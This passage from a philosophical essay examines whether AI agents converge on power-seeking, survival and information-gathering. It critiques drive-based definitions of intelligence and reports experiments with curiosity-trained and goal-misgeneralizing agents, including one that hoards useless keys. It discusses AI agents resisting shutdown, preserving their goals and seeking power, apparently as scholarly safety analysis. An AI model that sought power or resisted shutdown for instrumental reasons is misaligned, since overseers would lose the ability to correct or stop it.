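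These proportions apply only to this bet, and many more agents would want information that bears on many later decisions. But the theorem gives no reason to reduce uncertainty that doesn't affect any decision, whereas the information term in expected free energy rewards learning even when no decision depends on it.

### Ranking situations by power

Tarsney treats options and information together. He represents a situation by the set of "lotteries" the agent could bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. An agent has more power if it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from. He then asks what an agent with random goals would choose. He draws these goals without favouring any outcome or ruling out any goal, except that the agent can't be indifferent to everything. The agent picks at random between equally good options.

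There are several ways to say that one range is wider than another, and they give results of different strengths.

| What the more powerful situation offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other situation, plus others | More than half the time |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | With probability 1 |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, plus others | At least half the time |
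| A range that extends beyond such a copy in every direction | More than half the time |

The third row can be a draw even if one side offers more choice. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a lottery with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down, so random agents are equally likely to go either way.

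The first two rows support some familiar claims about survival and resources. A dead agent can't affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival keeps that lottery available and usually adds others. All-purpose resources such as money might widen an agent's range in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this idealizes a good deal. Most real choices require giving something up, so the first two rows rarely apply exactly.

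He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can veto any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with 1/6.

An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should choose the veto, because the boost would still leave a 1/6 chance of the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should choose the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting what it wants instead of 1/3. So we can't say which situation gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing which of these goals is more common among agents.

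Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation gives an expected-utility maximizer better prospects, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But pursuing power is risky for agents with many rivals, and it may rule out things they want, such as a quiet private life.

### Costs, commitments and goals that close options

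Even something that would help with most goals may not be worth pursuing. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to pursue it because it isn't worth the time it would take. He adds that more options take longer to consider, so it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has prepared. Having more options than other people may also cause resentment.

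Small penalties matter a good deal in the tree. If going right carries a penalty of 0.1, the share of goals that recommend it falls from 75% to 65%. If the penalty is 0.25, the share is almost exactly half, and going right no longer has an average advantage.

Some goals also favour closing options. Gallow's examples include an agent that wants only to die and can do so now, and one that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. The second would be foolish to stop on the way to the shop to gather resources or improve its mind. Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims about convergence allow for such exceptions.

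Commitment is another reason to have fewer options. In the third row of the junction table, an agent that expects its tastes to reverse does better on average if it goes left. It could also go right if it could commit to its present favourite, as Ulysses committed himself by having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of his paper, Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips but would give some up to avoid free information. At the end of a game, the agent can hand over one paperclip or keep it. A perfect predictor has already predicted this choice, and gave the agent 100 paperclips in advance if it was going to hand one over. Before choosing, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

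If the agent finds out, it will keep the last paperclip, since handing it over can no longer affect what it knows it has received. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent ends up with nothing. If the agent stays ignorant, it will treat its own choice as evidence of the prediction and hand over the paperclip, ending up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips. An agent that takes its own later reasoning into account will therefore give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant.

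This doesn't refute Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent will use what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Here the agent can't rely on itself to do that, and the predictor has already acted on its prediction of how the agent will respond. The case illustrates Bostrom's proviso that the usual models of information don't allow agents to see into one another's minds.

### Gallow's three biases

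Gallow tests the claims on Bostrom's list by drawing an agent's desires at random. In his model, an outcome is a complete way the world might be, which normally includes what the agent chose. He assumes that no outcome is more likely to satisfy the agent than any other, and that the agent's desires about different outcomes are independent. In a single choice between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the figure of 3/4 for the tree, because three of the tree's four complete plans (left, or right and then B, C or D) begin by going right.

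In more complicated choices, he finds three biases. The first is a mild bias towards options that leave less to chance, which isn't the same as wanting information. Suppose an agent has two options with certain results and a third that is an even gamble between two other results. If we draw the values of all four results from the same bell curve, each certain option is best for about 35% of goals and the gamble for about 30%. The gamble is best less often because its value is the average of two results' values, which are rarely both high.

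The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between X and Y, and can first change its desires so that it will choose Y. The change makes no difference if it already prefers Y, and if it prefers X, it would end up with Y instead. So no goal that concerns only X and Y gives it a reason to change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

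The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day for ten days. The game ends when it takes one, and it must take the tenth if it gets that far. There are ten possible plans, and nine begin by waiting. If the agent can stick to a plan and the plans are otherwise alike, it will wait on the first day for 90% of goals.

Gallow finds no bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources. Survival gives an agent more choices, but it may also leave more to chance, because a new and disruptive agent makes the future harder to predict. The bias towards having more choices can therefore conflict with the bias towards leaving less to chance, and Gallow says he has no idea which will be stronger in a particular decision.

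Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree about survival because they differ on what counts as the same outcome. For Tarsney, an agent that lives and does nothing can get the same lottery as one that dies, so surviving removes no options. In Gallow's model, outcomes can include whether the agent is alive. If they do, a living agent can't get the outcome that death offers, and some agents may want that outcome. The same applies to information, since someone may not want to know how a novel ends. The claims that free options and free information are never harmful therefore hold only for goals that are not themselves about having options or information.

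### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that something would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it. For example, he has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even the first claim needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, for example that it means making success more probable.

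Thorstad also objects to counting goals by rearranging the values they assign. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these numbers, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes more rearrangements favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

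His other objection concerns how we count states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. An agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. Each state might stand for some harmless mental activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Proposition 6.9 implies that entering it is best for most goals.

One could accept this, but then designers could lure most agents into Dreamland, and the tendency to resist shutdown would be easy to deal with. Alternatively, agents might regard all the states of Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad finds this more plausible, but notes that it undermines the original argument, which counted states to conclude that most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

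The tree has the same problem. If A comes in nine versions that the agent can choose between, there are twelve outcomes, and going right is best for only 1/4 of goals. That figure would be right for agents that cared about the differences among the nine versions as much as the difference between B and C. But someone has to decide which differences goals are likely to be about, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

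Thorstad's point about what agents will do weakens predictions of their behaviour. It does much less to weaken the claim that options and information are useful for many possible goals, since robbing a bank would still bring him useful money. His point about counting states affects both the predictions and the claim about usefulness.

### How near to universal each means is

No single percentage applies to all these cases. The table gives the strongest defensible claim about each means, judged by the results above.

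| Means | How widely goals recommend it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra options at no cost | Harmful to no goal that concerns only outcomes, if the agent will choose well later | The agent will choose badly later, or prefers not to have the choice |
| More options in place of others | Best for most goals in certain symmetrical situations, in Turner and colleagues' sense of "most" | The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes |
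| Free information | Harmful to no goal that concerns only outcomes, in Good's conditions | It is worth nothing if it can't change a decision, and can do harm if others predict how the agent will respond |
| Survival | Useful to most goals if death is a single outcome or offers nothing that inaction doesn't | Gallow finds no general bias towards it |
| Resources | Useful wherever they produce more of what the agent values | Getting them may cost the agent more than they are worth to it |
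| Varied futures without control | No general advantage | An agent may value variety for its own sake |

Under the right conditions, options and information that an agent gets without giving anything up don't make it worse off. This is the closest thing to a universal result. How many goals the extra options and information help depends on the situation, and the number falls when the agent has to give something up for them. Control and relevant information are useful for very many goals in very many situations, which is enough to call them convergent instrumental goals. But nobody has shown that almost every goal recommends keeping as many options open as possible, or reducing uncertainty as far as possible, regardless of what else the agent would have to give up.

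## The argument that drive-based definitions mistake a means for an end

Open options and relevant information help with very many goals, so capable agents will often pursue them whatever else they want. Critics of drive-based definitions say that a theorist who observes this behaviour and calls it the goal of intelligence has mistaken a means for an end. Nearly all good cooks keep their knives sharp, but nobody would define cooking as the pursuit of sharp knives. We can set out this objection, the conflation charge, in four steps:

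1. Almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to keep its options open and reduce its uncertainty.
2. So capable agents with very different final goals will all do these things.
3. The evidence for drive-based definitions is that capable agents do these things.
4. So the evidence gives us no more reason to think that agents want options and information as ends than to think that they want them as means.

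AI designers often reward a system for exploring, which makes exploration one of its final goals. But a system could also explore because it has worked out that exploring will help it win a game or find food. So the fact that people often build systems the first way doesn't show that intelligence requires exploration as a final goal. And even if every intelligent system did want to explore for its own sake, it could also have any number of other final goals.

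Exploration can be a means to a goal even though it competes with other actions. A system that always takes the action it currently estimates is best may settle for a mediocre result and never discover a better one. But a system that looks far enough ahead can explore for the sake of its goal, whenever what it might learn is worth more than what it gives up. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximizes reward, needs no separate drive to explore because it evaluates every possible future, while agents with limited computing power need some explicit mechanism. A built-in drive to explore can therefore substitute for planning that an agent is unable to do.

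### Testing the premises

The results on convergence support only a weaker form of the first step, which is that keeping some options open and gaining some information are useful for very many goals in many situations.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, gives an unusually clear example of the reasoning that critics object to. He defines an agent as a system that sustains itself through a balance of curiosity and empowerment. He then checks six standard instrumental goals and finds that none falls outside these two drives. He puts resource acquisition and freedom from interference under empowerment, and self-preservation under both drives. Self-improvement, better technology and protection against counterfeit utility (signs of success without actual success) each go under one or the other.

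Kapelko treats this match as support for his definition. But if curiosity and empowerment are convergent instrumental goals, we should expect this match, because most useful means give an agent more knowledge or more control. The match is also loose. Kapelko admits that his definition has rather weak formal grounds and that he has no precise list of instrumental goals.

His list leaves out one important item, preserving an agent's present goals. If someone reprogrammed Omohundro's chess robot to lose on purpose, its empowerment would stay the same, because it could still make the same moves. It could also keep learning, but it would do very badly at its original goal of winning. So at least one means that is useful for many goals doesn't fit easily under either drive.

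A means that suits most goals will not suit all of them, so watching many agents can help show whether they want options for their own sake. Suppose each agent chooses between outcome A and a junction where it can pick B, C or D, as in the tree described earlier. An agent that wanted only options would always choose the junction. Agents that care only about the outcomes, with goals drawn independently at random, would choose it three times out of four. If one agent chooses the junction, this favours the view that agents want only options by just 4 to 3. If ten agents all choose it, the evidence favours that view by about 18 to 1, because ten agents that care only about outcomes would all do so only about 6% of the time. But if only seven or eight of the ten choose it, they can't all be pursuing options alone, and the split is what we would expect from agents that care only about outcomes.

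The fourth step is therefore right about evidence that capable agents usually keep their options open, but evidence that they always do would support a drive. There are many exceptions, such as people who marry and Marcus and Davis's ape that takes the grapes at once. The simulations can't provide that evidence either, because their designers chose situations in which many different goals would lead to the same behaviour.

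Not every drive theorist argues from the behaviour of capable agents, although the third step requires that they all do. Wissner-Gross argues this way when he cites upright walking, tool use and cooperation. His simulations instead start from the drive and produce the behaviour. But other objectives can produce the same behaviour, as a reward for staying alive did with the cart and pole.

Friston and colleagues argue instead from what any object must do to persist. The charge doesn't apply directly to this argument, but a similar objection does. Persisting is useful for almost any goal, so whatever an agent must do to persist may be only a condition of pursuing its ends. People must breathe to do anything, for example, but breathing isn't their purpose in life. The charge doesn't apply at all to Klyubin and colleagues, because they recommended empowerment as a guide for agents with nothing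 specific to do.

### The drive as a description

A defender of these definitions can answer that the drive isn't a goal. A stone that rolls downhill loses potential energy without wanting to, and an intelligent system might increase the variety of its future paths without wanting options. A theorist who says only this hasn't mistaken a means for an end, because they have made no claim about ends.

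The description then has to be accurate, and it often isn't. A chess robot that delivers checkmate ends the game, leaving itself no further moves. A scientist who takes a post abroad gives up the posts she could have had at home. "Intelligent systems keep their options open" is at best a rough generalization, like "rich people own houses".

We also can't infer motives from a description of this kind. We can usually find at least one quantity, and often several, that a consistent agent behaves as if it were maximizing, so finding one doesn't show what the agent wants. Yet Friston and colleagues expect genuinely intelligent machines to ask questions on their own initiative, and Wissner-Gross says that ordinary goal-seeking follows from the drive for freedom of action. Both are claims about what intelligent systems will try to do. Anyone who defends the definitions as pure descriptions has to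 give up these claims or find other support for them.

### The drive as part of what intelligence is

Some philosophers, called constitutivists, think that every agent has a particular aim simply because it is an agent. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes constitutivism as a family of views meant to ground norms in whatever standards, motives or aims make something an action or an agent. The usual comparison is to chess, where someone who moves the pieces without trying for checkmate (or at least a draw) isn't really playing.

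The philosopher Katsafanas summarizes the two best-known versions. David Velleman holds that whenever an agent acts, she aims to understand what she is doing and why. Christine Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself, roughly by making oneself a unified agent who is the author of her actions. A drive theorist could similarly claim that pursuing open options or low uncertainty is part of what it is to be intelligent, whatever else a system pursues.

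Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected to constitutivism by imagining a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aim that agency supposedly requires. When told that it isn't an agent, the shmagent replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and asks why it should care about being one. Enoch argues that agency is optional in the same way that chess is. Someone who doesn't care about checkmate can decline to play, and the rules of chess give him no reason to start.

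Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, defends constitutivism against this objection by arguing that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity, including chess, is also an exercise of agency. Second, we can ask whether to play chess without playing it, but we have to act as agents to ask whether to be agents, because weighing reasons is something agents do. Even someone who decides to stop being an agent, permanently through suicide or temporarily with a sleeping pill, uses an agent's standards to decide. A shmagent that joined the argument would therefore already have accepted the standards it claims to ignore.

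Ferrero doesn't try to show that any substantive norms follow from agency, and some critics doubt that they do. These critics accept that we can't escape agency in a minimal sense, such as responding to reasons, but they argue that constitutivists need a richer sense to derive anything interesting. Leffler thinks the standard reply to the shmagent objection seems defensible, but that the objection returns in new forms.

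A drive theorist who borrows this defence faces two difficulties. The first is that a system might have to keep its options open to count as intelligent and still want those options only as a means, just as investors seek a return for the sake of something else.

These drives are also much easier to escape than agency is. Ferrero's argument gives us no reason to rule out a "shmintelligent" system, one that predicts, plans and reaches its goals superbly but doesn't value open options for their own sake. A woman who asks whether to keep her options open is weighing reasons, but she isn't thereby trying to keep them open, and she may be about to sign a contract that closes most of them. The drive to reduce uncertainty is harder to escape, since anyone who sincerely asks a question presumably wants to be less uncertain about the answer. But the woman may want only that one answer, and only because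 she has a decision to make.

### The drive as a stipulation

A theorist can also say that the definition is just a choice of words. Physicists define "work" so that a porter who carries a suitcase along a level platform at a steady speed does no work on it, even though the porter is working in the ordinary sense. A theorist may likewise reserve "intelligence" for systems that try to keep their options open. Such a definition can't be false, so simulations can't provide evidence for it.

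The definition becomes a problem when a theorist uses it to draw conclusions about people or machines that are intelligent in the ordinary sense. Replacing "intelligent" with an invented word, such as "optionist", helps to check for this. Optionists pursue open options by definition, but to claim that people are optionists, or that any machine able to outplan us will be one, the theorist needs evidence and has to use it to answer the charge of conflating a means with an end.

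Ability-based definitions are partly stipulative too. Legg and Hutter, for example, chose how much weight to give simple environments. But they started from what ten psychologists' definitions had in common, so their definition has some claim to describe the ordinary idea. A drive theorist who makes the same claim has to explain why an excellent planner with little interest in keeping options open wouldn't be intelligent.

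### A dilemma about content

All three defences leave open how much the drive requires of an agent. If the drive is broad enough to fit every possible goal, it adds no further end. Active inference is the clearest example, because it can express almost any goal as a prediction. But if the drive requires something specific, some highly capable agents will lack it.

| Proposed drive | A capable agent that the definition would leave out |
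|---|---|
| Causal path entropy | Any agent in a fully deterministic world, where the force is zero |
| Empowerment | One that will give up control of a pole to let it fall to the right |
| Maximum occupancy | One that wants to do the same thing in the same way every day |
| Knowledge alone | One that learns only what it needs for its task |
| Expected free energy with any preferences | Almost none, because its curiosity can count for next to nothing |

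Kapelko's definition has a similar result. He says that when a system's behaviour doesn't affect its curiosity or empowerment, the system isn't acting as an agent but pursuing the goals of a "mesa-optimizer", an optimizer that training has produced inside it. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips makes one more, just as it predicted. It has learned nothing and gained no control, so by this definition it isn't acting as an agent, even though it is achieving its goal.

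A defender could propose that intelligent agents have ordinary goals but also value options a little for their own sake. We can test this on the tree with four outcomes, each with a random value between 0 and 1 to each agent, by adding a bonus to the value of going to the junction. A bonus of 0.01 raises the share of agents that go there from 75% to 76%, so ordinary goals still explain almost all of the behaviour. A bonus of 0.5 raises the share to 98%, but then about 94% of the agents that like A best give it up to have a choice among outcomes they like less, and it is hard to see why that should make them more intelligent.

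### Primary goods and the value of freedom

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for means that serve many ends, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or their own idea of a good life. These people can't ask for whatever suits their particular ends, so they ask for primary goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes income and wealth as "all-purpose means" that people need to pursue their interests and keep their self-respect.

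Rawls's thought experiment resembles the method of drawing goals at random to see which actions serve most of them. He needed to assume that people would rather have more primary goods than fewer, but he didn't conclude that a good life consists in collecting them. Someone who defined a rational person as a collector of primary goods would make the mistake that critics find in drive-based definitions.

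The philosopher Ian Carter's work on freedom complicates the contrast between means and ends. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview, Carter (2021) distinguishes two kinds of value that freedom can have. Its specific value comes from the particular things we are free to do, so the specific value of being free to cross a street depends on what is on the other side. Freedom's non-specific value is the value it has as freedom, whatever we are free to do. Carter argues that if freedom has non-specific value, we have a reason to care how much of it we have overall.

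This need not be the value of an end. In Carter's terms, freedom can have non-specific value as a means to something else or as a part of something else. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, illustrates this with someone who is sure that a blue car is the best way for her to travel. She could be wrong, so another option is useful as insurance. A train is better insurance than a red car, because if she is wrong about the blue car, she is probably wrong about the red one too. She values the train as a means even though she doesn't know which goal it will serve or whether she will ever take it.

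So an agent that keeps options open with no particular use in mind may still want them only as a means, just as someone may save money without knowing what for. The number of options is also a poor guide to their usefulness. Garnett imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers a large choice of fonts on the marriage licence. Its citizens have many options but very little insurance against having been wrong about how to live. Garnett nevertheless argues that a neutral ranking of people's options should give some weight to their number.

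Freedom can also be part of an end. Many liberals believe that acting on one's own judgement is an essential part of a flourishing life. Gustafsson argues in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that valuing freedom of choice for its own sake leads to a paradox. But even if the liberals are right, their claim is about what is good for people, and it doesn't follow that a system which doesn't care about choosing for itself is unintelligent.

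### Whether universal AI maximizes empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi appear to answer the conflation charge directly. AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and they claim to show that it also maximizes empowerment. They conclude that such an agent would seek power out of an intrinsic drive for control as well as for future reward. If they are right, the same agent is ideal under both a drive-based definition and an ability-based one.

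Their argument uses Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible plan. They divide a quantity called variational empowerment into two parts, which we can write as

$$\mathcal{E} = I(Z;H) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} D_{KL}\big(\pi^{*}_i\,\|\,\zeta_i\big)\Big]$$

- $Z$ is the agent's next few actions, and $H$ is the history that results from them.
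- $I(Z;H)$ is the mutual information between the two, which Hayashi and Takahashi identify with empowerment.
- $\pi^{*}_i$ is the optimal policy at step $i$, and $\zeta_i$ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour at that step.
- $D_{KL}$, as before, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, here $\pi^{*}_i$ and $\zeta_i$.

As Self-AIXI learns, its prediction approaches the optimal policy and the divergence shrinks to zero. Variational empowerment then rises until it equals $I(Z;H)$. Hayashi and Takahashi take this to mean that an optimal agent also maximizes empowerment.

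The conclusion doesn't follow. A variational bound is an estimate of a quantity that is too hard to calculate exactly. The estimate can't be higher than the true value, and it is "tight" when the two are equal. Making the bound tight improves the estimate without changing the quantity.

An agent in the corner of the grid described earlier has a one-step empowerment of 1.58 bits. If the divergence is 1 bit at first, the agent's variational empowerment is 0.58 bits. Once the agent predicts itself perfectly, its variational empowerment rises to 1.58 bits, but it may still be in the corner. A cell in open space would give it 2.32 bits. To seek empowerment, the agent would have to compare the cells and move to a better one, and reducing the divergence doesn't make it do that.

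The meaning of $I(Z;H)$ is also a problem. The derivation takes the agent's actions from the optimal policy. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so unless there is a tie, its history already determines its next action, and that action carries no information. For a single step, $I(Z;H)$ is therefore zero, and the bound becomes tight at zero bits. Hayashi and Takahashi also use a version of the policy in which better actions are only more probable than worse ones. This keeps the information from being zero, but it isn't AIXI's rule. If $I(Z;H)$ instead means the most information that any choice of actions could carry, it measures what the agent could do from its current position rather than what it will try to do.

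Hayashi and Takahashi say the agent would look for states with more control because maximizing reward often requires control. This is plausible, but it is a claim of instrumental convergence. They also imagine an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has a lot of control and one where it has little. They say that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer more control because it could lead to valuable strategies later. But AIXI takes later rewards into account, so it could have the same preference for the sake of reward alone.

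In an appendix, they add that the extra term in Self-AIXI's objective doesn't change which policy is optimal. If the agent follows the same policy it would follow for reward alone, its behavior is no evidence that it wants control for its own sake. The ideal agent might still seek power as a means, but the paper doesn't establish that it has a separate drive for power.

### Convergent goals as a measure of ability

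Convergent instrumental goals may still help us recognize intelligence. AI-safety researchers have discussed calling an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them. The aim is to avoid judging every agent by one fixed goal, as Legg and Hutter do when they count only reward. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would do badly on a test that counts staples, however clever it was. But machines with either goal need energy, and a capable one would probably get plenty of it, so we could compare their abilities without deciding what goal either should have.

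This proposal reverses the role of options and control in drive-based definitions. A doctor can use a baby's weight to judge its health without treating weight gain as the baby's goal. Song and colleagues used empowerment this way when they estimated it for language-model agents given quite different tasks. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the proposal concerns what an agent tends to achieve across many situations, so a capable agent would still count as intelligent after one piece of bad luck.

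The measure isn't perfectly neutral about goals. An impatient agent would score badly because it wouldn't spend time gathering energy, and an agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would score even worse, even if both planned well. A machine that hoarded energy forever and never made a paperclip could score higher than one that used its energy to make them. The measure is also of little use for a system that only answers one question at a time, since more energy or influence may not help it with the next answer. Counting its correct answers would be a better test, unless it gave wrong ones on purpose.

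## How to tell whether an agent wants options as a means or as an end

An agent that wants options for their own sake often behaves just like one that wants them for something else. To tell the two apart, we have to find situations in which they would act differently. Aubret and colleagues give the example of two students doing their mathematics homework, one because he finds it interesting and the other to get a good grade. We can't tell which is which by watching them work. But if the teacher announced that the homework no longer counted towards the grade, the second student would probably stop.

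### Four tests

One test is whether the agent ever gives up its options. In the tree described earlier, going right leads to a junction with a choice of outcomes B, C and D. Suppose the agent can also stay at the junction. An agent that wants to reach B within ten steps has to leave in time, even though it will then have no options left. An agent that maximizes its empowerment stays. Looking one step ahead, it has 2 bits of empowerment at the junction, where it can reach four different places, and none at B, which it can never leave. The test needs a deadline because a patient agent that wanted B could otherwise keep putting off its departure.

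Maximum occupancy agents complicate this test because they value varied behaviour and will sometimes leave the junction even though B, C and D are dead ends. If only the variety of actions counts, such an agent has a 77% chance of staying at each step when the discount rate is 0.9, and a 96% chance when it is 0.99. When it leaves, it is equally likely to go to B, C or D, whereas the agent that wants B always goes to B. We may therefore have to run the test several times and record where the agent goes.

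We can also watch what an agent does when its options are about to become useless. Suppose a robot wants only to collect as many tokens as possible before noon. At one minute to noon, it has time either to pick up one more token or to unlock a door to ten new rooms. It will take the token, while a robot that wants options for their own sake will unlock the door. This test requires that the robots can keep moving after noon, because otherwise the new rooms would give neither of them any options. The woman with the savings account and the miser face a similar test when they learn that they can never spend their money.

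A third test is how much the agent will pay for information. In the bet described earlier, between a sure 0.6 and an even gamble on 1 or 0, an agent that wants only to maximize its average payoff will pay at most 0.2 to learn the gamble's result before choosing. If an agent pays 0.3, it must have some other reason to want the information. That reason might be another bet on the same event, so it helps to compare what the agent will pay for different pieces of information.

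| Information on offer | Sure payment | Amount of information | Most that an agent wanting only money will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of the gamble | 0.6 | 1 bit | 0.2 |
| A tip that is right 75% of the time | 0.6 | 0.19 bits | 0.075 |
| A tip that is right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.03 bits | 0 |
| The result of the gamble | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |

An agent that wanted money but also valued each bit of information at 0.1 for its own sake would pay up to 0.3 in the first row and up to 0.1 in the last. The same test works for options. If an agent wants options only as a means, and values outcome A at 0.6 and the best outcome beyond the junction at 0.7, it should pay no more than 0.1 to go to the junction instead of A.

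The last row of the table also illustrates a test of relevance. The sure payment is now as good as winning, so the result of the gamble can't improve the agent's decision. An agent that still pays to learn it either values the information for its own sake or has a use for it that we don't know about. The test only works if the information costs something, because an agent has no reason to refuse useless information that is free.

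We could test whether an agent wants irrelevant options by going back to the original junction, without the stay action, and adding an outcome E that the agent likes less than all the others. An agent that cares only about outcomes will give up nothing to have E available. But E raises the junction's one-step empowerment from 1.58 to 2 bits, so an agent that wants empowerment will give something up for it.

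### Counting futures in Go

In a 2013 interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross used Go to support his theory. He said good players of chess and Go try to preserve as much freedom of action as possible. His example was that the best Go programs sample possible futures and choose the move that preserves "the greatest fraction of possible wins". But a program that follows this rule can behave quite differently from one that maximizes its freedom of action.

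Suppose a program has to choose between two moves.

| | Move one | Move two |
|---|---|---|
| Possible continuations | 100 | 10 |
| Path entropy, if they are equally likely | 6.64 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Continuations that the program wins | 30 | 9 |
| Fraction that it wins | 30% | 90% |

A program whose goal is to win chooses move two, while one that maximizes the variety of its futures chooses move one. Even a program that counted only winning futures would choose move one, because it leads to 30 of them and move two leads to 9. The rule Wissner-Gross described divides the number of wins by the number of continuations, so a move gets no credit for leaving many futures open.

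The fraction is only a rough guide to the chance of winning, because it treats the remaining moves as random. The program could win after either move if it chose every remaining move for both sides, but in a real game its opponent chooses half of them, and good programs need to allow for that. Even so, a better forecast of the opponent's replies would only make the program better at choosing moves that win.

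The two aims are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same move. If move one led to 90 wins out of 100 and move two to 3 out of 10, both programs would choose move one. Room to manoeuvre usually helps a player early in the game, but a player who is ahead may do better to simplify the position. A defender of the theory could say that the only freedom that matters is the freedom to win. That would give the right answer in Go, but only by defining freedom in terms of winning.

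### Agents trained on curiosity

Experiments with trained agents have an advantage over observations of people and animals, because the researchers know what they rewarded. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no reward for scoring points, in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. A neural network predicted a simplified version of the next screen, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error.

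The curious agents nevertheless scored higher than random button-pressing did in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers simplified the screen. In Breakout, where the player knocks down bricks with a ball, a long run of hits produces complicated patterns of bricks that are harder to predict, so the agent collected points as a by-product of looking for surprises. When curious agents controlled both sides of a game of Pong, the rallies became so long that the game software broke down.

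The agents also learned to avoid dying, although the researchers had hidden the signal that a game was over. Dying sent an agent back to the start, which it had seen many times and could predict well. Survival was therefore a means to the agents' final goal, which was surprise.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lay them out to lead players from one new thing to the next. Such games are therefore a poor test of whether an agent wants novelty or points. Someone who saw only a curious agent's rising score in Breakout would probably conclude that it wanted points. In some games, however, seeking novelty did not lead to higher scores, and curious agents could even score worse than random ones.

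In another experiment, the researchers placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms and gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the room. When the researchers added a reward for curiosity, the agent usually learned to reach the room every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The channels didn't help the agent find the last room, but they were unpredictable, so changing them kept producing prediction errors. Learning became much slower, though some agents eventually reached the room consistently. This experiment is close to the relevance test. The researchers wanted curiosity as a means of finding the room, but they had built it into the agent as an end.

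The "noisy-TV problem" is older than this experiment. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He first rewarded agents for prediction errors and then proposed rewarding them only for errors that shrink over time.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration near such distractions an open problem. It proposes Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards an agent for improving its predictions. Like Orseau and colleagues' later knowledge-seeking agent, this agent gets no lasting reward from random channels.

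This makes exploration more efficient, but the agent still doesn't want information only as a means. Suppose the television showed the same thousand pictures in a fixed order. An agent rewarded for learning progress would have a reason to memorize them, even though they would be just as useless for finding the last room. To test whether an agent wants information only as a means, we need to offer it information that it can learn but can't use.

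### The agent that went on collecting keys

Training can also accidentally turn a means into something like an end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it touched and used up one key for each chest it opened. It received a reward only for opening chests, so a key's only value was the option to open one later.

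During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

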